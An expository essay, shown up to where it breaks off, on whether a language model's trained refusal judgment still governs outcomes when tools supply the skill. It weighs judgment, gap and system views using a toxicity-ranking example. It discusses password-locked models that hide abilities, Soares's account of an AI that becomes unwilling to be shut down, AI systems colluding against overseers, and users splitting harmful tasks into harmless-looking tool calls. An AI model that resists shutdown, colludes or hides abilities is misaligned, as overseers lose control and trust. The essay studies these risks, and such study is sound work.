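# When a language model's competence comes from its tools: does its trained judgment still govern the outcome?

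## What a tool adds to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. On its own, the model can describe how to send an email but cannot send one, and it cannot look up the current weather. Developers get round these limits by connecting it to outside software, such as calculators, search engines, company databases, code interpreters, scientific simulators and sometimes other AI models. These are usually called tools, and a model that uses them to work towards a goal is an agent.

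*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the calls and their inputs. The program does work that the model may be unable to do, while the model decides when to run it and with what input. Training shaped the model's habits, including its habit of refusing harmful requests, but that training did not produce the program. It is an open question whether those habits still govern the outcome when the program does the skilled part, and the answer depends a good deal on what the tool contributes.

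### The tool-call loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The developer has written a short definition of a weather tool, with its name, a sentence on what it does, and a list of the inputs it takes, here a location. The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and manages its input, gives the model this definition along with the user's question. The model can then answer in prose or write a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. If it writes a call, the harness runs the weather program and gets back, say, 25 degrees Celsius. It adds the result to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation to the model again, which writes either the answer the user sees or another call. This loop can repeat many times before the model answers.

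*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning how tools behave by using them, formally describes how a model calls a tool. In its description, the model generates the call fragment by fragment, as it does any other text, then continues generating with the result added to its input.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. The model receives the developer's definition of the tool and the result of the call, but not the code that produces the result. So if the definition leaves out a side effect, the model has no sign of it before the first call, and perhaps none afterwards.

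The call decision is the model's choice of whether to call a tool, made before it has seen any tool output. The model makes this decision by default, but OpenAI lists settings that let a developer require a call, force a particular tool, or rule out calls altogether. The loop normally ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a length limit, and Anthropic also lists refusal as an ending.

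### Skill, knowledge and reach

Wang and colleagues sort tools into those that compute, those that perceive and those that act. Here it is more useful to sort them by whether they give the model skill, knowledge or reach.

Skill is competence at doing something. A code interpreter adds skill when it totals a year of bank transactions without error. Simulators also add skill, as do specialist models, which are models built for one technical task that a language model can use as tools. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, which can predict an uncharacterised protein's structure from its sequence. An agent that combines existing software cannot do this without AlphaFold or a related model.

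Knowledge is information that the weights do not hold, such as today's weather or the balance of a particular account. Reach is what a tool lets a model access or change, such as files, records, money and messages. A tool that issues a refund for a lost order, another of OpenAI's examples, adds reach because it lets the model move money. It supplies almost no skill or knowledge, since anyone could fill in the form.

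A single tool often supplies more than one of these. Wang and colleagues point out that SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can compute a square root, read a record or insert a new one, depending on the query. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts everything from a calculator to a full desktop environment as a tool, and a desktop supplies all three. The labels therefore describe a particular use of a tool better than the tool itself.

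In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) sorted tool operations by whether a language model would need outside help to do the same thing. An operation counted as external if it met any of six criteria: it changes the state of something, needs live data, needs private data, handles more data than fits in the model's input, involves complex computation, or handles something other than text, such as images or sound. By these criteria, 26,616 operations were external and 1,286 were internal. Only the computation criterion is clearly about skill, though the one about images and sound may be too. The sorting was automatic, but three human annotators relabelled a sample of 400 tools and agreed with about 90% of the labels. Because the labels are based on what each tool appears to do, they describe what tools are for and don't measure what models lack.

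Most safety experiments on tool use give the model tools for accessing data or taking actions. Few give it a tool that supplies skill. A finding about a tool that issues refunds, for example, may not hold for a protein model.

### Latent ability and tool-supplied competence

If a model fails at a task and then succeeds once it has a tool, one explanation is latent ability, which is ability that the weights already contain but that shows only under the right prompt, sampling or set-up. Elicitation is any method, such as a better prompt, more attempts or a little further training, that brings out this ability without adding competence from outside. The other explanation is tool-supplied competence, which is skill or knowledge that the tool contains and that the model cannot reproduce without it.

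In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created an unusually clear example of latent ability by training models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone who tested such a model without the password would have concluded that it lacked the ability. But further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully restored the ability, and so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch.

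Much of the safety literature uses "elicitation" more broadly than this. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities, and its list of techniques includes access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet, alongside better prompts and repeated attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) likewise groups tool use with prompting and with picking the best of several answers. It measures each improvement by the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount, and most of the enhancements it surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. This measure suits an evaluator who wants to know the most that somebody could do with a model. It is less helpful for asking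 what trained judgment governs, because it counts a gain from a better prompt, which draws on abilities the model already had from training, the same as a gain from a simulator, which may not draw on them.

Whether a competence comes from the tool also depends on the model. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026), which introduces a shared toolbox for agents, tested a weaker and a stronger model on the same kinds of task. GPT-4o-mini did better with tools throughout. GPT-5-mini was already strong without them in mathematics, science and medicine, so tools helped it less there, and the weaker of two toolboxes could lower its performance. Tools mattered most on tasks that required outside actions. A calculator adds little for a model that can already multiply, but even a strong model needs a tool to issue a refund.

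A log full of tool calls is poor evidence about where a model's competence came from, because a model may call tools it doesn't need. Li and colleagues gave 18 models a set of tasks that the models could do unaided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 96% of them right, but by the paper's scoring it called a tool anyway on roughly four in five. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity can tell whether a tool is needed, even when the model then makes the wrong decision about calling one.

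### Telling the two apart by measurement

A better way is to measure how often the model alone, the tool alone, and the two together succeed on 100 tasks whose answers a checker can verify. In the tool-alone condition, a fixed script, written in advance and containing no language model, feeds every task to the tool in the same way. The evaluator then gives the model alone many more attempts at each task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

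Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model alone solves 5% of 100 tasks, the scripted tool 10%, and both together 70%. The combination solves far more than the two parts added up, so each must be contributing something. But these figures don't show whether the model could have solved the tasks without the tool if given more attempts, because that depends on how its 5% is spread across tasks. If it has an independent 5% chance at every task, 25 attempts will solve about 72 of the 100 (the chance of failing 25 times running is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%). If it always solves the same five tasks and never the others, it will solve only those five however many attempts it gets.

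| Model alone, 1 attempt | Tool alone, fixed script | Both together | Model alone, 25 attempts | What the pattern points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 70% | 72% | Latent ability; the tool mostly saves attempts |
| 5% | 10% | 70% | 6% | Tool-supplied competence that needs the model to operate it |
| 5% | 68% | 70% | 6% | Tool-supplied competence that hardly needs the model |

*All figures in the table are invented.*

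A model with a code interpreter can run code, read the error message and try again, so part of the improvement that seems to come from the tool may come from the extra attempts. The comparison is fairer if the model also gets a similar number of attempts without the tool.

The test needs tasks that nobody can pass by guessing, because enough attempts at short or multiple-choice questions will produce the right answer by luck. If the model alone eventually succeeds at such a task, the ability was in the weights. If it fails, the ability may be missing, or repeated attempts may be the wrong way to elicit it. For example, a password-locked model sampled repeatedly without its password might go on imitating the weaker model. A careful tester would try further training on good demonstrations before attributing the success to the tool. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this check is also limited,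 because good demonstrations may not exist where the hidden ability exceeds what the human demonstrators can do.

*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) tests a model in four successive conditions. The model first reasons in plain text, then uses the tool-call format with no tools available, then calls tools that return nothing useful, and finally calls the real ones. The difference at the last step is what the tool itself contributes. Any earlier gain or loss comes from the format and the back-and-forth of making calls. Without the intermediate conditions, a tester could credit a simulator with an improvement that came from making the model set out its problem in an orderly way.

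Published work has run parts of the test. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated attacks on a company, includes something close to the tool-alone condition. It compared language-model agents with fixed playbooks, and the agents did significantly better, so the tools alone did not account for the agents' performance on those tasks. The tools mainly supply knowledge from the company's records, though some also contain detection logic, such as flagging risky users. The benchmark includes runs without those detection tools, which is the right comparison for separating skill from access.

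*SO-101 Bench* (2026) concerns skill more directly. It pairs the language model GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5, a model that controls a robot arm. Sol plans, locates objects and places them, but hands the grasping to Galaxea. In simulation, Galaxea alone succeeded in 53% of 60 episodes, with 93% success on the easy ones and 13% on the hard ones. When Sol was in charge and used Galaxea as a tool, success stayed at 93% on the easy episodes and rose to 77% on the hard ones, so Sol added something that Galaxea lacked. How much Galaxea added to Sol varied by task. For moving objects, Sol succeeded in 8 of 12 episodes without Galaxea and 7 of 12 with it, so Galaxea added nothing measurable there, but it helped on every other family of tasks. Twelve episodes is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that whether the tool supplies the skill can depend on the task, even with the same model and the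 same tool.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that a text-only model can match some tool outputs only by guessing them. But someone still has to run the comparison to measure what a particular tool adds to a particular model.

### Trained judgment and refusal training

Trained judgment means the dispositions a model learns in training for deciding whether to act, refuse or ask. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers collect requests that the model should decline, show it responses that do so, and adjust its weights to make such responses more likely. In further rounds, they score the model's own responses and reward the good ones. The rewarded response is usually a written refusal, a few sentences addressed to the person who asked. In the tool-call loop, the model instead has to decline by withholding a structured request that the user may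 never see, possibly at the tenth step of a task whose earlier steps were harmless.

A model's judgment can affect that loop when the model decides whether to call the tool, writes the inputs, and uses the result, but not inside the tool itself, whose code the model never receives. This is one reason to distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it would do with a capability if it had it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the European Union's code for general-purpose models asks companies to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, and access to tools is an affordance. Adding a tool immediately changes a model's affordances but doesn't change its weights, which hold its trained propensities.

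### What "never present in training" means

Current models are trained to use tools. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes one method, in which a model working on a mathematics problem may write code at any turn. A sandbox runs the code and returns the output or an error message, and the reward depends on the final answer. Training can also target specific tools. Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact interfaces of five of its tools, including those for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and it calls these interfaces "trained-in". But it says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers defined themselves.

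A model that meets a tool it never trained with has practice at writing calls, but no experience of the competence behind this particular call. That competence was absent from training in the sense that no training episode contained the tool's outputs, so training never rewarded or corrected what the model did with them. A tool with a new name doesn't necessarily add such a competence, since a hundredth weather service offers nothing that the others lacked. A new competence can also come through a familiar interface. Claude has had a lot of practice with shell commands, but anyone can install a simulator released last week and have Claude run it from the shell.

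Skill at calling a tool carries over to unfamiliar contents, at least in a small controlled case. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch to look up facts about invented people in a database. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts tended to memorise them and did badly when the researchers swapped in a new database. Models trained on more facts learned to write general queries, which worked on databases of facts they had never seen. This is about the easiest kind of transfer, since the tool supplies knowledge and the model only has to fill a name into a fixed query. Still, it shows that a model can operate a tool competently without having seen its contents. The experiment did not test whether a model's judgment about what it ought to do with those contents transfers as well.

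Models commonly gain tools after release. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, and the harness then fetches the new list. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests agents whose tools change after deployment, found that access to a larger catalogue raised accuracy at considerably greater cost, so added tools do change what a system can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed), lists newly linked tools as a reason to test a system again.

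The question is whether a model's trained judgment still decides what happens when a tool does the skilled work. This matters because the people who run a model can change its tools at any time after its developer has trained and tested it.

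## Three views of what governs the outcome

There are three main views about what decides the outcome when a tool does the skilled work. On the judgment view, the model's trained judgment decides, because a tool does nothing until the model calls it. On the gap view, trained judgment does not extend to abilities the model didn't have during training, so nobody can rely on it there. On the system view, the outcome depends mainly on who is using the model, what they leave out of their requests, and what limits the harness puts on the model's calls.

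The clearest statements of the judgment view and the gap view are about AI capability in general, and the clearest statement of the system view is about people who misuse language models. Few of these writers had tools in mind, so applying their arguments to competence that comes from tools is an inference, and some of the arguments apply better than others.

To compare the views, suppose a drug company connects a language model to a program that predicts how poisonous a molecule is, which the model cannot do itself. The company's chemists use the predictions to rank drug candidates and discard the dangerous ones, but the same ranking also identifies the most poisonous molecules. A user then uploads a file of molecules and asks for the ten most poisonous.

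### The model's judgment governs

The case for the judgment view goes like this:

1. A tool does nothing until the model writes a call.
2. Whether a call is acceptable depends on what it is for and what it will bring about. A model can judge that without being able to do the tool's work.
3. Judging outcomes is easier to learn than bringing them about, so a model's judgment should hold up in situations where its own skill runs out.
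4. A model that is unsure about a call can decline it or ask, usually at little cost.
5. So the model's judgment decides what the tool ends up doing, however far the tool's skill exceeds the model's.

The claims about tools are inferences from how the tool-call loop works. The claim that nothing happens without the model has an exception, because developers can force a tool call. The claims about judging and caution come from Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers intend or, more broadly, in accordance with human values. Millidge responds to a common worry that a system's abilities will improve too fast for its alignment to keep up, and gives five reasons to expect its alignment to be more robust than its abilities.

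One reason comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The reward model scores new answers, and the main model learns to write answers that score well. Millidge points out that reward models work well even though they are often very small, sometimes a single layer on top of a large language model. Language models also seem to learn a fairly robust understanding of human values from ordinary text, because people write about values so much.

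Another reason is that checking is generally easier than producing. Verifying a proof, for example, takes far less computation than finding one. Millidge sees the same pattern in people, who seldom mistake a bad outcome for a good one but often fail to bring about the outcome they want. Young children also know what they want long before they can get it. Finally, a system that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will mostly do fine, whereas one that doesn't know how to achieve something has no such easy rule because it has to explore.

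The comparison with proofs matters most for tools because it suggests how a model could supervise a program more capable than itself. But someone checking a proof already has the proof, whereas a model decides whether to call a tool before it has any output to check. If the tool issues refunds, the money has gone by the time the model gets a result. If the tool predicts toxicity, the prediction comes back as text, and the model can still decide whether to pass it on, unless the harness shows it to the user directly. So the argument works better for tools that supply skill, like the toxicity predictor, than for tools that supply reach, like the refund tool.

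Even then, the model must be able to interpret the tool's output. A language model that cannot predict toxicity can still interpret a list of molecules with their toxicity scores. But it may extract very little from the coordinates of an unfamiliar protein, and in that case checking the output takes nearly as much skill as producing it.

The point about small reward models has a similar limit. A single added layer can judge well because the large model beneath it already represents most of what the layer needs. This is good evidence that judgment takes few added parameters once a model has the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence about domains where most of that knowledge is in the tool.

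According to the judgment view, the model in the toxicity case will behave like a sensible person who knows no chemistry. That person could not rank the molecules, but would not need toxicology to find a request for the ten most poisonous ones odd and ask what they were for. Without a good answer, the person would decline, and the program would never run.

A stronger version of the view is that good judgment is the only control needed. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, call this the "Alignment Sufficiency" hypothesis, under which a fully aligned model would keep its own harmful capabilities in check, making separate restrictions on them redundant. They reject the hypothesis because alignment depends on context. For example, a model ought to treat a classroom differently from other settings, but that lets people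 pass off harmful requests as educational ones. In the toxicity case, the user could claim to be listing substances for a safety poster. A model with good values and no way to check the claim might reasonably believe it.

Millidge's own reservations are about the step from judging well to acting well. Millidge argues that AI systems will understand human values as they grow more capable, but admits to not completely understanding how training instils values in the part of a system that chooses actions. Millidge also accepts that a reward model may have blind spots, which a more powerful model could find if it trained directly against the reward model's scores. OpenAI reported a related, disappointing result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the effect of one type of alignment training faded as the tests moved away from the training material.

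With tools, the gap between judging and acting would appear when the model decides whether to make a call. A model might explain, when asked, why a certain call would be dangerous, and then make that call in the middle of a long task. That result would be consistent with Millidge's claim about understanding, but it would contradict the judgment view of tools, which requires the model's understanding to control its calls.

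### Judgment does not reach abilities absent from training

The gap view begins from what training can and cannot teach:

1. Training teaches a model how to behave in a limited range of situations.
2. Outside that range, skills tend to keep working, because the facts that make a method work are the same everywhere. Nothing comparable keeps the model's conduct in line with what its developers wanted.
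3. A new ability gives the model options that it never had in training, so no training signal ever scored its choices among them.
4. Connecting a tool adds an ability without any further training.
5. So a model's judgment about how to use that ability is unreliable, even if its judgment was excellent in every situation that its developers tested.

The best-known argument for the difference between skill and conduct is in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Soares compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and so gave humans hunger and sexual desire, which led to reproduction in the conditions of the time. Humans later became intelligent enough to understand reproduction and pursue it deliberately, but they invented contraception instead.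 Their instincts had led to reproduction only while humans lacked the ability to separate sex from it.

To explain the difference, Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as the laws of arithmetic hold for every pile of apples. A system that improves at some tasks therefore tends towards general competence, which Soares calls an attractor. But general competence is compatible with almost any goal, and Soares sees no equally strong force pulling a system's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.

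He illustrates this with a fictional company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The company teaches them to pursue an objective described in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes highly capable in domains far beyond its training, where it is no longer willing to be shut down.

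That story is about a system capable enough to master physics and bioengineering and threaten the whole world, so only part of the argument applies to a toxicity predictor. Soares expects that trained good behaviour won't extend to new abilities. He also expects a highly capable system to acquire reasons to override that behaviour, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal it might have. A tool could plausibly give a language model abilities that its trained good behaviour doesn't extend to. It is much harder to see how a toxicity predictor would give the model reasons to resist its developers, since it doesn't improve the model's planning or give it goals.

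In another respect, tools fit the argument better than Soares's own subject does. In a follow-up post, Soares considers an objection he attributes to Vivek Hebbar, though he warns that he may have it wrong. The objection is that training adjusts a model in many small steps, and each step that makes the model more capable can also teach it something about what its trainers value. With a good enough measure of what they value, training should produce a model both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all of the model's gains in capability come from training. He expects many of them to come from elsewhere, in the way that much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes.

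People can reasonably doubt that reply as a forecast about AI in general, but it is true of a tool connected after release, because no training step accompanies the new ability. The comparison with textbooks is imperfect. A person who studies a chemistry textbook gets better at chemistry, but a model's weights don't change even if it calls a toxicity predictor a thousand times. Textbooks are more like tools that supply knowledge than tools that supply skill.

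The narrower idea of mismatched generalization supports the gap view without any forecast about superhuman systems. Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training fails to carry over to a domain in which the model is capable. This can happen because a model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may have an ability that its refusal training didn't cover.

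The concept describes abilities already in the weights, so extending it to tools is again an inference, though an easy one. If safety training has to be as broad as capability, then anyone who connects a new tool can, in an afternoon, make the model's capabilities broader than its safety training. This version of the gap view doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence or a model with bad aims.

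*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that safety training might lag even where a model understands what people want. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, and the paper claims that this tendency helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned". On this view, confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Someone who accepts this can agree with Millidge that models will understand human values and still doubt that models will act on them.

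On the gap view, the model in the toxicity case has probably learned to refuse people who ask in writing how to make a poison, but it may never have learned what to do when someone asks it to send a file to a program and sort the results from highest to lowest. That request looks like ordinary data processing, which training rewarded thousands of times. So unless training linked the two requests, the model may well sort the file, even though it would refuse if a user asked it directly for a poison a minute later.

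If a narrow range of training situations causes the problem, a wider range should reduce it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends this as an easy improvement that is likely to help in some ways. For tools, developers could train models on harmful requests that involve many kinds of tool calls. On the gap view, this would help most with tools that resemble the ones in training. Outside developers define most of the tools given to models, as Anthropic reports for Claude, so some tools would always be very different from those in training.

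Soares responds to the charge that no evidence could count against his view. He says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind, because he expects models to get better at such tests before the failure he predicts. He admits that this is inconvenient, since most of the warning signs he would expect have already appeared, and people who were sceptical of them will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He names some things that could persuade him, including a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without the predicted failure.

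The tool version of the gap view is much easier to test, because a researcher can attach a tool to an existing model today. But models have already gained many modest abilities, such as translating between languages, without their trained behaviour obviously breaking down. Soares's defenders can answer that only very large leaps in ability are relevant, but then they cannot also use his argument to predict trouble from a toxicity predictor, which is a modest and narrow gain. The gap view of tools therefore has to rest mainly on mismatched generalization, with the argument from evolution as a loose analogy.

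### The surrounding system governs

The system view puts less weight on what a model is like and more on what it can see:

1. The same output, or the same tool call, can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.
2. The model often cannot see the setting, and someone who intends harm can keep it hidden.
3. So even a model with perfect values will sometimes have to choose between helping with something harmful and refusing legitimate work.
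4. Other parts of the system can see or control things that the model cannot. Examples are permissions on the tool, records of each user's past requests, and defences at the place where the harm would happen.
5. So those other parts affect the outcome more than the model's judgment does.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument about context in 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself is usually ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document. The malicious content is in the document, which the model writing the email is never given, so the model could be sure of not writing phishing emails only if it stopped writing emails altogether.

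Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped one. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. They conclude that "we cannot delegate safety questions to models", especially questions about misuse.

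The essay is about what models write, but its argument extends easily to tools. A model with an email tool can send the phishing message as well as write it, but it still can't see what is behind the link. The tool lets the model do more but gives it no information about the message's purpose, so the model can't judge the request any better than before, and its mistakes have larger consequences.

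Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend defences outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses protect people from phishing whether a human or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour reviewing a user's past activity. A model has to judge each request as it comes, while an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from the same account and may have evidence of an actual attack. A log of tool calls could allow the same kind of review, and it would include calls that looked harmless one at a time.

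The essay is mainly about people who deliberately misuse a model or use it improperly, such as students who cheat on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. It therefore applies better to the user who wants the ten most poisonous molecules than to a model that deletes the wrong files through bad judgment. Vishwarupe (2026) similarly argues in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing a model on its own is not enough to establish how well aligned it will be in use.

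Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, supports the system view for a different reason. He argues that nobody needs to trust any single model if the system around it has the right structure. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a wide range of services, with agents as one kind of service rather than the natural form that intelligence must take.

Drexler later described a structure he calls an open agency, in which some AI models propose plans and others criticise them. In the fuller account he gives in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), from his newsletter AI Prospects, humans choose among the plans with advice from competing AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out limited tasks with a budget and a schedule, and separate systems monitor the results. Human organisations already work roughly this way. No one who builds a spacecraft understands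 all of it, and the organisation does not rely on every employee being trustworthy.

In his follow-up post, Soares objects that if the separate services in this plan are too limited, they will not achieve anything important, and if one of them is capable enough to matter, the whole alignment problem will reappear inside it. But Drexler does not rely on limiting the components. He says the labour can be divided without dividing the competence, and that a highly capable model could fill any of the roles. Safety is supposed to come from having different systems propose, choose, act and check.

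Drexler also claims that guaranteed good behaviour from a superintelligent AI would be neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He argues that a well-designed agency can get trustworthy results from components that nobody fully trusts, and that even a well-behaved AI could be deployed by incompetent or malicious people. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that AI development has been moving toward the kind of system he describes, and that systems of many components are now dominant.

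This last observation supports the system view less than it may seem to, because a single model fills most of the roles that Drexler wants to separate, even though the ordinary tool-call loop has several components. His argument shows that a developer could build a system whose structure governs the outcome. Whether a particular system works that way depends on how its developer set it up.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe possible stronger limits on sensitive tools, such as one that operates a bank account. They consider any misuse of such a tool by the model unacceptable, whatever the cause, and think training alone cannot guarantee that it won't happen. One alternative is information-flow control, in which the system labels each piece of text the model reads by how far to trust it, then tracks which pieces may have influenced the model's output. If an untrusted web page may have influenced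 a request to move money, a fixed rule blocks the request, regardless of what the model decided.

A rule of this kind can give a guarantee that a model's judgment cannot, but only if the labels are correct. Tracking the influence of each piece of text can also take more computation than generating the response. And anyone who runs a model whose weights are public can remove the limits around it. For these reasons, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining controls on training data, on the weights and on the surrounding system. They criticize the judgment view but don't fully support the system view.

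On the system view, the model's judgment of the request would matter fairly little in the toxicity case. A user who is refused can ask for an ordinary safety screen of the same file and pick out the entries ranked most toxic. A user with access to the program might not need the model at all. The outcome depends more on whether the company controls who may run the program, records the files they submit, and has someone review the records.

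Narayanan and Kapoor accept exceptions. Some material, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and they think it is important to train models to refuse to produce it. They originally gave non-consensual intimate images as another example but withdrew it, because a model cannot tell whether the person pictured consented. They noted, though, that many developers block all nudity, which gives up much less than blocking all email would. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

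The example of intimate images suggests that a model's refusal can govern the use of a tool without any information about the context, as long as refusing everyone does little harm. A general-purpose chatbot could decline all toxicity rankings and most of its users would never notice. The drug company's model could not, because the company's chemists need those rankings every day. The same model with the same tool can therefore be a good safeguard in one deployment and a useless one in another, which is a point in favour of the system view.

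Drexler gives most attention to a different objection, that the AI systems in an agency might collude against the people they work for. He replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly. It becomes harder among many diverse systems with conflicting roles and limited communication, particularly if a single honest one can expose the rest. He thinks good engineering leads to the conditions that make collusion harder anyway, since diverse proposals and independent critics also improve the work.

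That may be right for a carefully designed agency. A developer in a hurry might, for example, just have a second copy of a model approve the first copy's tool calls. Because the two copies share all their training, they are likely to share blind spots even if they don't collude. If the gap view is correct about the first copy, it is probably correct about the second, and the extra check would add less safety than it appears to.

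### Where the views disagree

The judgment view and the gap view make conflicting predictions about what a model will do with a new tool. The system view is mostly about what happens as a result, so it is compatible with either. A model might refuse every harmful request while determined users get what they want by another route, or it might make harmful tool calls that the harness blocks. Experiments that count refusals can therefore help decide between the judgment view and the gap view, but they can't refute the system view.

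To find out how much the system matters, a researcher would have to vary the model and its surroundings separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless model causes harm in 40% of test runs and a careful model in 10% when the tool has no restrictions, and that strict permissions lower these figures to 5% and 4%. Switching to the careful model then reduces the harm rate by 30 percentage points without restrictions, but by only one point with them. In this example the model's judgment governs the outcome when the tool is unrestricted and hardly matters when permissions are strict, so the views may each be right about different deployments.

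The clearest test between the judgment view and the gap view would use two tools that do the same harmful thing, one with an alarming name and one with a bland name, and would describe the effects of both accurately. A model that judges by effects should treat the two tools alike, while a model that relies on resemblance to its training examples should refuse the alarming one more often. Vague descriptions would make the result less informative.

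Whether tools add abilities that the weights lack matters most to the gap view. If a tool mainly draws out latent ability, safety training at least had a chance to cover that ability. The gap view would still be relevant, since mismatched generalization also affects abilities in the weights, but tools would no longer be a special case. If the tool supplies competence that the model entirely lacks, training on the model's own abilities could not have prepared it in the same way.

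The views also lead to different advice about testing. If good judgment carries over to new tools, a developer can test a model on a varied set of tools before release and expect the results to hold for tools that appear later. If it extends only to the kinds of tools covered in training, each new kind needs its own test. If the system governs the outcome, testing each kind of tool is not enough, because a new group of users or a change in permissions could alter the outcome even when the model and the tool stay the same.

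| Point of dispute | Judgment view predicts | Gap view predicts | System view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do tools really exceed the weights? | It makes little difference, because judging a call does not take the tool's skill. | It makes a large difference. The further a tool goes beyond the weights, the less reliable the model's judgment about it. | What matters is the combined ability of user, model and tool, wherever it comes from. |
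| Do refusals carry over to tool calls? | Yes, at similar rates, because the purpose of the request is the same. | Only partly. Refusals weaken as calls look less like the training examples, and training on calls helps. | Even if they do, users can split a harmful task into calls that look harmless. |
| Do models judge unfamiliar tools by their effects? | Yes, if the description states the effects. A new name changes little. | Often not. Models respond to names and wording that resemble their training. | Models have only the description to go on, so permissions matter more than their judgment. |
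| Does judgment survive supplied knowledge? | Yes, and better information should improve it. | It weakens where the supplied material makes the situation unlike training. | It depends on where the material comes from and what the harness allows it to trigger. |
| What does a refusal prevent? | The harm, whenever the task needs the model. | Only the kinds of harm that training taught the model to refuse. | Little, if the user has another route to the tool or the result. |
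| Can anyone test this in advance? | Largely. Good results on a varied set of tools should hold for new ones. | Only for tools similar to those in the test. | Only with the tools, users and permissions of the actual deployment. |

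## Whether tools exceed the weights or only draw ability out of them

The gap view depends on whether a tool can give a model abilities that its weights lack. Mathematical proofs show that it can, for both computation and facts, and experiments with Python on competition mathematics mostly support them. But the proofs also apply to some additions that contain no competence, such as a place to keep notes. Nearly all of this evidence concerns tools that supply skill or knowledge, and none of it tests whether a model will refuse to use them.

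### The limits of training on text alone

Heng Lin and Zhongwen Xu, in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, begin with a claim about training without tools. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output y, where y is the whole text from start to finish. The support of the model is the set of outputs whose probability is above zero:

supp(p) = { y : p(y|x) > 0 }

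The claim comes from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model writes many answers to problems with checkable solutions, and training makes the answers that pass the check more likely. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argued that such training keeps a model close to what it could already do. Lin and Xu quote the paper's theorem that the trained model's support lies inside the support of the base model, the one that training started from. The reason is that the model learns only from its own outputs. If the base model gives a correct solution zero probability, it never writes that solution, so the check never rewards it.

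Taken literally, the theorem tells us little about real language models. The last step of the network, a function called softmax, turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. A real model therefore gives every possible text some tiny probability, including a flawless proof that nobody has found yet. Wu and colleagues make this point themselves in the current version of their paper. A more useful idea is empirical support, the set of outputs whose probability is at least some threshold ε:

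supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y|x) ≥ ε }

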